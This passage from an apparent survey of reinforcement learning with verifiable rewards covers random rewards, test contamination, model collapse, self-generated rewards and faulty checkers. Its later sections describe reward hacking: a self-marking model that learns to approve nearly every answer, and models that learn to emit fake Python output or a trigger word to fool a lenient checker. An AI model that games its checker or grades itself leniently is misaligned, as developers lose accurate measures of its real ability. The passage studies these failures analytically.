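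In 2026, Rahman and colleagues found that training on just eight questions improved pass@16 as well as average accuracy. Sixteen attempts are too few to test Yue's claim, since a base model may need hundreds to catch up. The experiment also suggested that a model can just memorize the answers during RLVR, because a checker that tests only the final answer gives full marks to a memorized one. Llama models reached a nearly perfect reward on the eight questions sooner than Qwen models but improved less on new questions, and their working often didn't support their answers.

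Part of the dispute is about what "could already do" means. A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, so in principle a base model could write any proof by accident, but for long tasks that probability is too small to be useful. If a proof takes 100 steps and the model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the figure to 99 per cent per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. Someone could describe this as the same ability used more reliably, or as a new ability to prove theorems the model couldn't prove before, and no experiment would show which description was right.

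The loss of range that Yue and colleagues found is a drawback, but how much it matters depends on how people use the model. Someone with an exact checker and plenty of computing power can run a base model hundreds of times and keep the one answer that passes. But a person asking for advice about a tax return has no such checker and can't pick out one right answer among 63 wrong ones, so she should prefer the model that is usually right the first time.

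### Why random rewards sometimes work

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were based on correctness. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the model learning which of its answers were correct. The same random rewards gave little or no gain to models from other families, such as Llama.

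This shouldn't happen according to the simple account of GRPO. If a coin decides each reward, right and wrong rollouts both have an average advantage of zero, so the updates should push the model around at random. Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis that predicts this random drift when rewards contain no information about correctness.

Shao and colleagues traced the gain to clipping, a rule that stops any one batch of rollouts from changing the model too much. A common version stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a fifth. A token that starts at 2 per cent reaches that limit at 2.4 per cent, but one that starts at 90 per cent would have to reach 108 per cent, which is impossible, so the rule never limits its increase. Clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to do.

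Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to write Python code in its working, without running it, and its answers were more accurate when it did. Training with random rewards increased the share of answers containing code from about 65 per cent to over 90 per cent. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping from the training algorithm, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model's score. Telling the model to use Python before this training raised its score by about 15 points, half the gain from true rewards.

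Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test during pretraining. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. The Qwen model reproduced none of the questions from a test that appeared after its release. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems at random, so that no model could have memorized them, and found that accurate rewards improved the Qwen model while random ones did not.

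*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argued that neither clipping nor contamination is enough of an explanation, because random rewards can also help models that haven't memorized the test. It offered a third explanation, that the effect depends on how strong the model already is. A coin toss will mostly reward right answers if seven of a model's eight answers are right, but mostly wrong ones if only one is right. This explains why random rewards should do less damage to a strong model. It is less clear why they should improve it, since most of the answers the coin toss penalizes are also right.

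The Rahman study gives some support to the idea that the starting model matters most. After its team pretrained a Llama model further on mathematics and then trained it to imitate worked reasoning, the model began to respond to RLVR much as Qwen models did. But extra mathematical text can contain old test questions as well as useful methods, so this result doesn't establish whether the change came from stronger mathematical ability or from contamination.

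The clipping and contamination explanations are also compatible. If a model has memorized many of the answers but doesn't always produce them, a rule that strengthens its existing tendencies could make it produce them more often. The experiment on random arithmetic seems the most informative, because memory can't help there and the true rewards mattered. Together, the experiments are good evidence that we can learn little about a reward's value from a Qwen model's gains on MATH-500. Anyone proposing a new reward should compare it with random rewards, using several families of model and problems written after those models were released.

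### Do the gains carry over to tasks without a checker?

If RLVR mostly brings out ability a model already has, training on one subject might bring out ability in another. Rahman and colleagues tested for this transfer between mathematics and science. The table shows the improvement in percentage points after training on eight questions until the training reward levelled off. SCP-Hard is a set of difficult physics, chemistry and biology problems.

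| Model | Subject of the eight questions | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 25.3 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 7.3 | 1.8 |

Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight science questions improved its mathematics as much as training it on eight mathematics questions. Training a larger Qwen model on algorithmic puzzles raised its MATH-500 score by 21.0 points. Rahman and colleagues take such results as evidence that the models learn patterns of reasoning that apply across subjects. That may be part of the explanation, but eight chemistry questions can hardly have taught a model competition mathematics. More likely, training got the model to use mathematics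 it already knew, perhaps by working through a problem before answering and then stating the answer clearly. The doubts about MATH-500 and Qwen models apply to these results too.

Training transfers less well to subjects that pretraining covered thinly. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models on six kinds of task. The models improved at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, when they trained on other subjects. They improved at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mainly when they practised those tasks.

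In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those with large gains in mathematics didn't carry them over to other areas. The training method seemed to matter. When the researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, the copy trained with reinforcement learning kept its general abilities and improved on other kinds of reasoning, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at ordinary tasks such as answering questions about a conversation or following instructions.

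This may be because reinforcement learning works on answers the model wrote itself. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that this training tends to reach good performance on a new task while changing the model's overall behaviour less, and that models that change less also forget less. The process may resemble how a pupil who improves her own essays keeps more of her style than one who copies out someone else's. Keeping existing abilities is still a more modest benefit than gaining new ones.

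Even the tests that Huan and colleagues counted as having little to do with reasoning had answer keys. This is hard to avoid, because measuring improvement requires some way to tell better answers from worse ones. These studies therefore show how well gains carry over from one checkable task to another, including tasks not used in training. To find out whether training on mathematics improves a model's advice on knee replacements, researchers would need to randomly assign patients to advice from the model as it was before or after that training, then compare how well the patients could walk.

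Some of what a model learns from mathematics should be useful in medicine. If it has learned to recheck its calculations, it may detect that the doses in a treatment plan don't add up to the stated total. If it has learned the wrong drug for a condition, rechecking the plan won't reveal the mistake, because the arithmetic can still be correct.

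## What happens when a model learns from its own outputs?

A language model can write thousands of worked answers in the time a person needs to mark a few, so developers have good reason to train models on their own outputs. They can have a model imitate text it wrote earlier, or reward it for answers it gives often or confidently. The data processing inequality implies that neither method adds information about the world, though either might help a model make better use of what it has already learned. Early results can look excellent, but problems usually appear later.

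### How repeated copying loses variety

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in a model trained repeatedly on model-generated data. It happens even when the model is a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose only parameters are its mean $\mu$ and its variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how widely the values spread.

Suppose a researcher measures 100 women, fits a bell curve to their heights and throws the measurements away. She then has a computer draw 100 heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and carries on like this for many rounds. The usual estimate of the variance is the average squared distance between the $n$ values and their own mean $\bar{x}$. But $\bar{x}$ is always in the middle of the sample, so the values tend to lie closer to it than to the mean of the curve they came from:

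$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2-n(\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

On average, the first term on the right equals $n\sigma^2$. The last term equals $\sigma^2$, because the mean of $n$ values has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Dividing by $n$ gives an expected new variance of $(1-1/n)\,\sigma^2$, and after $k$ rounds it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_k^2\right]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2$$

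With 100 heights per round, each round removes on average 1 per cent of the remaining variance, so about 37 per cent is left after 100 rounds.

Statisticians often divide by $n-1$ instead, which keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent collapse. The variance still rises in some rounds and falls in others, and a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original variance. After 100 rounds, a typical run has about 36 per cent of its variance left, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up.

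The mean drifts too, because each sample's mean is slightly off and nothing in later rounds corrects the error. After 100 rounds of the first method, it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started, or 5 to 6 cm for women's heights. Rare cases disappear first. Only about one woman in 740 is more than three standard deviations taller than average, so a sample of 100 usually contains nobody that tall, and the next curve tends to make such heights even rarer.

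In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found the same loss in language models. They trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text generated by the previous one. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't usually delete their old data. When they added each new batch to the earlier ones, including the original real data, the error stopped growing without limit. The mean of a bell curve shows why. If the variance stays fixed and each batch replaces the last, every round adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error, so ten rounds bring ten times the error of one. If the batches accumulate, round $k$ contributes only a $1/k$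 share of the data, and the total error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right)$$

The sum in brackets never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. The researcher who keeps her original measurements therefore avoids collapse, but the computer's heights don't bring her closer to the true average.

### Filtering by an outside verifier

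Developers usually filter a model's outputs before training on them, perhaps with a grammar checker or a stronger model. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that this filtering can prevent collapse and even improve the model. But after many rounds, the model ends up matching the verifier, including its errors.

Suppose the average woman is 164 cm tall and the current curve is centred at 160. The verifier accepts any generated height within 10 cm of 166, its estimate of the average. With large samples and the standard deviation fixed at 7 cm, the accepted heights average 163.1 cm. Centring the next curve there and filtering in the same way gives an average of 164.5. The round after that gives 165.2, and later rounds approach 166. The first two rounds reduce the error from 4 cm to half a centimetre, and the rest raise it towards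 2 cm.

Yi and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The verifier in their proof only accepts or rejects examples, without revealing its own estimate of the weights. A stricter verifier makes the model converge to the same point faster. If the verifier has no bias, the model converges to the true weights, but this takes repeated rounds of training, even with unlimited samples in each.

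They found a similar pattern with handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images and a verifier on 60,000, then repeatedly retrained the generator on the 10% of its own images that the verifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. Without the filter, the images became much worse, and with weaker verifiers the improvement stopped early or reversed. The generator was never trained on most of the real images, but it learned a good deal from them through the verifier's choices.

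The results for text were less dramatic. When a small language model repeatedly trained on its own news summaries, keeping only the one-eighth that shared the most words with human-written summaries, its scores improved and then levelled off. Without filtering, its scores stayed near their starting level for 15 rounds, so retraining on unfiltered text doesn't always ruin a model quickly.

A perfect verifier can still be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a verifier that measures every error exactly and rejects examples whose error is above a threshold. A tighter threshold leaves fewer examples, and if the model's answers vary little, those left tend to be ones it already predicted well, so it doesn't learn much from them. When only some of the parameters could change, the final error first fell and then rose as the threshold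 got tighter.

### Rewards from votes and confidence

A model can reinforce some of its earlier outputs instead of copying them. A reward is intrinsic if it depends only on the model's own outputs. With majority voting, the model attempts a question several times, and the attempts that agree with the most common answer get a reward of 1. If five of eight attempts give 20 as the number of divisors of 360 and three give 24, the five get the reward, although 24 is correct. Confidence rewards instead favour answers whose tokens the model assigned high probabilities.

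He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) asked in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* what these rewards do to a model over time. The policy that maximises the usual training objective, with its penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model, multiplies the reference probability of every rollout by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With majority voting, $r$ is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the others. If the majority answer has probability $p$ before the update, its probability afterwards is

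$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is right. With $\beta=1$, an answer that the model gives 40 per cent of the time rises to 64 per cent after one round, 83 after two and 93 after three.

These figures are an upper limit, because a real training step moves the model only part of the way. They also assume that each round penalises distance from the latest model. Penalising distance from the original model instead would stop the answer at 64 per cent, as long as $\beta$ stayed the same.

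When He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, majority voting at first did as well as training on the true answers, or slightly better, on three competition tests. Then the model's accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning the training settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the problems.

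The rewards failed in different ways. One was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token makes that product smaller, so the model learned to write very short answers. Others rewarded low average uncertainty per token, and the model learned to repeat itself, because a phrase is easier to predict after it has appeared several times. Majority voting lasted longer, perhaps because it depends only on the final answer.

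In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each, rewarding confidence rather than agreement. In 22 cases, the model became surer of its initial answer, right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. This supports their view that intrinsic rewards sharpen what a model already tends to do.

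Training a model on its own outputs can help when its existing tendencies are good enough. According to Rahman and colleagues, majority voting improved Qwen models that had extra mathematical pretraining and a Llama model that they had prepared with extra mathematics and worked reasoning. In both cases, outside information had made the votes more reliable before the voting began. Other models in their experiments failed to improve, or improved and then collapsed. Rewards for confidence led to collapse in every setting they tried.

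He et al. suggest using the collapse to decide which models are worth training with RLVR. They count the training steps until the accuracy of the majority reward falls below 1 per cent. Across seven models, those that took longer to reach this point gained more from ordinary RLVR, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as RLVR. The researchers say the test needs no true answers, but measuring the reward's accuracy requires some.

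Collapse may not be as inevitable as they conclude. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) rewarded agreement and confidence together and added a penalty that restrained the 2 per cent of tokens most responsible for the model's loss of variety. After 340 steps, their model had kept about 89 per cent of its peak accuracy on school mathematics problems, while the accuracy of models trained on either reward alone had fallen to zero. At 126 problems per step, the run covered about 43,000 problems, counting repeats, whereas the most stable run in the other study collapsed after about 68,000. The combination clearly delays collapse, but a longer run would better show whether it prevents it.

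### Why small sets were safe

Training with majority voting didn't cause collapse when He and colleagues used few problems. They trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 and 128 problems, but accuracy fell with 512 or more. Training on a 40-problem competition paper without its answers also improved the model's performance on that paper and on a different one.

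A stranger result came from training the model on 32 problems chosen because its usual answer to almost all of them was wrong. It became more certain of those answers, yet its scores on two competition tests improved. The model can't have learned the right answers from these rewards, but it may have learned to finish its working and state an answer clearly, much as random rewards brought out useful habits in other Qwen models.

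The researchers think that a small set of problems changes the model only locally, and they found that training on one moved the model less far from its starting point. GRPO itself may also contribute, because a problem stops changing the model once all eight attempts at it agree. With 32 problems, the model quickly reached near-complete agreement, but with thousands, there is almost always another problem on which its answers still differ.

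A company could therefore adapt a model to a small batch of unmarked questions without much risk of ruining it. But the company can't assume that more consistent answers are more accurate. A model that gave the wrong tax allowance six times in ten might now give it every time.

### Why wrong votes can push the right way

Training on majority-vote answers at first works about as well as training on true answers, which is surprising if voting only strengthens the answers a model already tends to give. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at a whole batch of problems instead of one. Each update adds together the changes computed from all the problems in the batch and applies the total to one set of parameters. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it.

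Each problem is like one person's push on a heavy crate. If 60 people push north and 40 push in random directions, those 40 pushes mostly cancel out, leaving a combined push equal to that of about 6 people, so the crate still goes almost due north. If all 40 push east, the crate goes well off course, even though the same proportion of people are pushing the wrong way, because the 40 pushes add up.

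Wilson and colleagues calculated how rewards based on majority votes and rewards based on true answers would each change five models before training. They compared the directions of the two changes using the cosine, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. After they corrected for noise from the choice of problems, the cosine was 1 to within the margin of error, meaning that both kinds of reward pointed in the same direction. The mistakes in the votes were almost unrelated from one problem to another.

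They then deliberately reversed some of the true rewards. Reversing 20 per cent at random left the direction of the average update intact. When they reversed the same share by length, penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the average update and the right direction fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31 per cent by length, the cosine was slightly negative, so the average update pointed away from the right direction.

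This also explains how a model can correctly answer a problem it used to get wrong, without being told the answer. One model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in a mathematics test. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, its most common answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance variation in the votes would produce. Getting better at algebra on one problem helps with another, even if the label on the second would have been wrong.

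Rewards based on true answers still gave better results. After the same 20 steps, the most common of 64 answers was right on 77.2 per cent of the MATH-500 problems with majority rewards and 84.5 per cent with true ones, up from 74.7 per cent before training. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors of successive steps tended slightly to point the same way, so they built up faster than random errors would. Their training runs were short and used only one model, so the results help explain why majority voting works early on but don't contradict its later collapse.

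They expect majority voting to do worst where a model repeats one mistake across many problems, or where training returns to the same problems until the errors add up. The first prediction seems right. A model that has learned an outdated dosing rule will apply it to every patient, so adding more patients won't average out the error. The second is harder to reconcile with the sets of 32 problems, on which training stayed stable through hundreds of repetitions. Perhaps the model's answers to those problems came to agree before the errors could add up.

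### Labels that predict one another

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed another method, which looks for agreement between the answers to different questions. Suppose a model has to label a thousand proposed solutions to arithmetic problems as right or wrong. For each solution, it estimates the probability of the label given the other 999 solutions and their current labels. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each one from the rest, and it loses points for contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to one sum. A search procedure starts with a few random labels, then adds and changes labels to improve the score. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

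The penalty for contradictions matters because, without it, the method could make the labels perfectly predictable by labelling every solution "right". With the penalty, the method did well on three tasks: checking school mathematics, recognising true answers to questions that people often get wrong, and judging which of two replies is more helpful. Training on the model's own labels did about as well as training on the reference labels and better than training on labels from crowd workers. The result on the second task is encouraging because pretraining text contains many popular misconceptions, and the model had apparently learned to tell them from the truth.

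But the researchers also invented a reader who preferred any poem that mentioned the sun, and the method predicted her preferences no better than chance. The model could recognize the word "sun", but it had no information showing that the word mattered to her. Labels based on rhythm or imagery would have been just as coherent. This is a practical form of the isolation objection to coherentism, since many sets of labels are coherent and only information about this reader could have identified hers.

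Coherence therefore works best for bringing out distinctions that a model already makes strongly. This is useful because a model may be better at mathematics than the people who would otherwise label its answers. Someone still has to check at least a few of the labels to find out whether they reflect the right distinction.

### Correcting an answer without feedback

People often ask a model to review its answer, hoping it will notice a mistake. Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two, because when asked to look for mistakes it changed right answers into wrong ones. Some earlier experiments had reported large gains, but the researchers who ran them had used the true answers to decide when the model should stop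 revising, so it never revised an answer that was already right.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" was a fair title in 2023, but it is too sweeping for models trained with RLVR. DeepSeek-R1-Zero can recheck its steps on new questions without an answer key. But it learned when to revise its answers by training with a key, so its success doesn't show that a model can learn to do this without one.

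Whether a model can train on its own verdicts seems to depend a good deal on the task. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote expressions and then judged whether they were correct. At around 200 steps, its verdicts became less accurate as it found expressions that it wrongly accepted. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model kept getting better at the puzzle. The success rate of a version already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80.

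The researchers call this an external reward because checking an expression is easier than finding one. But the model does the checking itself, so the feedback is external only in a loose sense. The check works because the question gives the target number and the model is good enough at arithmetic to notice that $7\times8-3$ isn't 54. A model judging its own medical advice has no similar calculation to rely on.

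In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points", with the same model judging whether each answer met the requirements. The model could raise its reward by writing better answers or by marking more leniently. By step 400, it was approving almost everything, and its own marks had risen even though its accuracy on a test marked by a program had fallen from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent.

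A separate, fixed marker removes the second way of raising the reward, though the model may still find answers that fool the marker. To keep self-marking accurate, Dash and colleagues also trained the model on answers with known verdicts and penalised it for approving too many answers.

### How little outside checking is enough

If a model's own rewards go wrong mainly because some votes are wrong, people might need to correct only those votes. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first used the true answers to find and remove every problem with a wrong majority answer. Training on the remaining votes stayed stable. They then tried to get a similar result with true answers to only 20 per cent of the problems, so they had to choose which problems to get answers for.

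The value of a label depends on the model's other attempts. Suppose five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are right, scoring by majority vote gives each of the five an advantage of about $+0.77$ and each of the three about $-1.29$. Scoring against the true answer reverses these signs, and so reverses what the model learns. If the other three are also wrong, scoring against the true answer gives all eight an advantage of zero. This stops the model from learning a mistake, but leaving the problem out would do the same without needing a label.

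Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to decide which problems need a label, using clues such as the length of the attempts and how the answers were divided. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and problems with the most trustworthy majorities go into training without a label. For the doubtful problems, the second estimates how much knowing the true answer would change the training update. The most valuable of these problems get a label, and the rest are left out. Labels that arrive during training also help improve the classifiers.

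The table gives average scores, in per cent, on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.89 | 14.72 | 25.39 |
| Majority votes only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| True answers for a chosen 20%, doubtful votes left out | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
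| True answers for all | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

With a fifth of the labels, the largest model came within a point of its score with full labelling. The middle model remained four points behind, so using fewer labels sometimes lowers the score more. Labelling a random fifth instead hardly helped, and training still collapsed, because most of the wrong votes remained.

Leaving out bad votes seems to matter as much as choosing good labels. When the researchers trained only on the labelled problems, even the random fifth gave better results than it had with the votes included. The experiment also used more outside information than the labels for 20 per cent of the problems, because its stated goal was the best version of the model at any point in training, and identifying that version requires true answers.

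*JURY-RL* (2025) replaces the human labels with a proof checker. The model attempts each question several times, and the system tries to prove in Lean that the most common answer is correct. If the proof succeeds, the attempts that gave this answer get the reward. If it fails, they get no reward, and training uses a weaker signal from the other answers. The system checks only one answer per question, however many attempts the model makes. On mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt was close to that of a model trained on true answers.

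If the system translates the question correctly, Lean won't verify a wrong answer, even if that answer wins the vote. But the translation can go wrong, as it did in several of OpenAI's mathematics papers. The system may also fail to prove a right answer. The model then loses a reward it deserved, but it isn't rewarded for a popular mistake.

These remedies are easier to apply in some subjects than in others. A teacher could supply true answers to a fifth of a set of mathematics problems in a few weeks, and Lean can check a proof in seconds. For questions like the one about diet and heart attacks, collecting even a fifth of the true answers would be impractical.

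## What happens when the checker is wrong?

Automatic checkers make mistakes even in mathematics and programming. A program that compares a model's answer with an answer key can reject a right answer written in an unexpected form. In a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of four settings of popular mathematics checkers. When the auditors rewrote the reference answers in mathematically identical forms, the strictest setting accepted 53.8 per cent of the rewritten answers and the most lenient accepted 95.2 per cent. Test suites more often make the opposite mistake and accept programs that don't work. When researchers added tests to HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, so that it had 80 times as many, models' scores fell by up to 28.9 per cent.

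Both kinds of checker test a proxy for what developers want. One compares symbols, though developers want correct mathematics, and the other runs a program on selected inputs, though they want it to work on every input. A proxy often becomes less reliable once someone has a reason to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, a careers adviser who earns a bonus for each satisfied client may start telling people what they want to hear. In reinforcement learning the measure is the target from the first step, so the success of training depends heavily on whether a model can raise its reward by exploiting the checker's mistakes.

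### How much signal random errors leave

Suppose a checker's mistakes are random, so that its chance of making one depends only on whether the answer is right. Let FPR be the share of wrong answers it accepts, and FNR the share of right answers it rejects. A right answer then earns a reward of 1 with probability $1-\mathrm{FNR}$, and a wrong answer earns it with probability $\mathrm{FPR}$. The difference is

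$$J=(1-\mathrm{FNR})-\mathrm{FPR}=1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that tosses a coin. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, showed how it affects the average reward $r$. If $r^*$ is the reward a perfect checker would give, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=\mathrm{FPR}+J\,r^*$$

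GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant FPR. The reward difference between right and wrong answers remains, but it is scaled by $J$.

Gupta and Joshi report the error rates that Cai's team measured for two checkers on MATH-500. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of the right ones, so $J$ is about 0.90. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of the right ones, so $J$ is about 0.50.

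If a model gets a question right in two attempts out of eight, the language-model checker will reward, on average, about 1.7 right attempts and 2.0 wrong ones, so more than half of the rewarded answers will be wrong. Training can still work, because a right attempt is more likely to be rewarded (84 per cent) than a wrong one (34 per cent), but it works less well. When Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 25.2 to 41.1 per cent with rewards from a rule-based checker, but only to 29.6 per cent with rewards from a language model.

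Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do over a whole training run. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, $\eta$ the size of the training steps and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in their simplified model of GRPO

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When $J$ is above zero, $p$ keeps falling and the model eventually answers correctly every time. When $J$ is zero, the model drifts without improving. When $J$ is below zero, right answers are less likely to earn a reward than wrong ones, and the model gets worse until it is always wrong.

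Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as $J$ is positive, random errors mostly change how fast a model learns, not how accurate it eventually becomes. But according to their equation, training with a checker that has the language model's error rates would take about 2.4 times as long as training with a perfect one to cut wrong answers from 90 to 50 per cent, and about five times as long to cut them from 10 to 1 per cent. Progress slows near the end because most of the rejected answers are right by then. If 95 attempts in 100 are right, this checker rejects about 15 right answers and 3 wrong ones.

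Gupta and Joshi tested the theory by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs and reversing some of the checker's verdicts. The model improved when $J$ was above zero and got worse when it was below. It scored 20.8 when there were no errors, but at $J=0.3$ it scored only 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. A longer run might have narrowed the gap, but developers usually penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, and with that penalty the theory predicts lower final accuracy when $J$ is lower.

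### Learning from rewards that are often reversed

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tried a much higher error rate. They reversed every reward on a random 40 per cent of the training questions, so the model was rewarded for wrong answers to them. The average $J$ was therefore $1-0.4-0.4=0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B still improved on MATH-500 from 4.82 per cent to 72.02, compared with 75.85 when all the rewards were correct. With half of the questions reversed, $J$ was zero and the model failed to learn, as the theory predicts.

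A starting score of 4.82 per cent probably reflects answers the checker couldn't read more than ignorance of mathematics. If so, much of the improvement came from bringing out what the model already knew, which may not require very accurate rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv's team reversed only 30 per cent of the questions, although $J$ was then 0.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found a similar pattern with other faulty rewards, which models tolerated on tasks they already handled well but not on tasks that were hard for them.

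Random errors can also do more harm than they did in Lv's experiment. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with a fixed amount of training and no clipping, in which random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In practice, many checker errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. If a checker wrongly accepts answers with a certain feature, a model can earn more reward by producing that feature more often. A model can't learn to cause random errors, because they don't depend on what it writes.

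Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers always knew the model's true accuracy. They then made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word.

When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers that way and usually still did the sum properly. Its accuracy stopped rising at 64.3 per cent. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program and then make up the output. Gupta and Joshi report that it finished with an accuracy of 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent after training with a correct checker.

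The two words led to different results because they went with different habits. Egashira and colleagues measured this with what they call the conditional advantage, which is the advantage a perfect checker would have given each answer, averaged over the answers containing the word. Suppose four of eight answers are right, so that each right answer has an advantage of $+1$ and each wrong one $-1$. If three answers begin with "Certainly" and two of those are right, the word's conditional advantage is about $+0.33$. If "python" appears in two answers, both with imitation code and both wrong, its conditional advantage is $-1$, so rewarding it teaches the model a bad way to do sums.

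When the experiment was repeated with many short phrases, common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage did little harm, because the model stopped using them before it could learn that they were rewarded.

The error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how much a checker will harm the model. If 5 per cent of the model's wrong answers contain the word before training, the checker's $J$ is 0.95. Once nearly all of them contain it, $J$ is close to zero. A checker that initially makes fewer mistakes can even do more harm. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept any answer close enough to the true total, and the model's accuracy plateaued. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the total, it made fewer mistakes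 at the start, but the model ended up worse, apparently because it learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

Systematic false negatives were much less dangerous. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. But if a checker rejected every answer on some subject, a model would have no way around it and would learn nothing about that subject.

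Using a perfect checker on some training steps helps, but how many steps need it depends on the error. For the error that made learning plateau, one step in ten was enough for learning to be only delayed. Egashira and colleagues had to use the perfect checker on every second step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct working.

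### Reward hacking without planted errors

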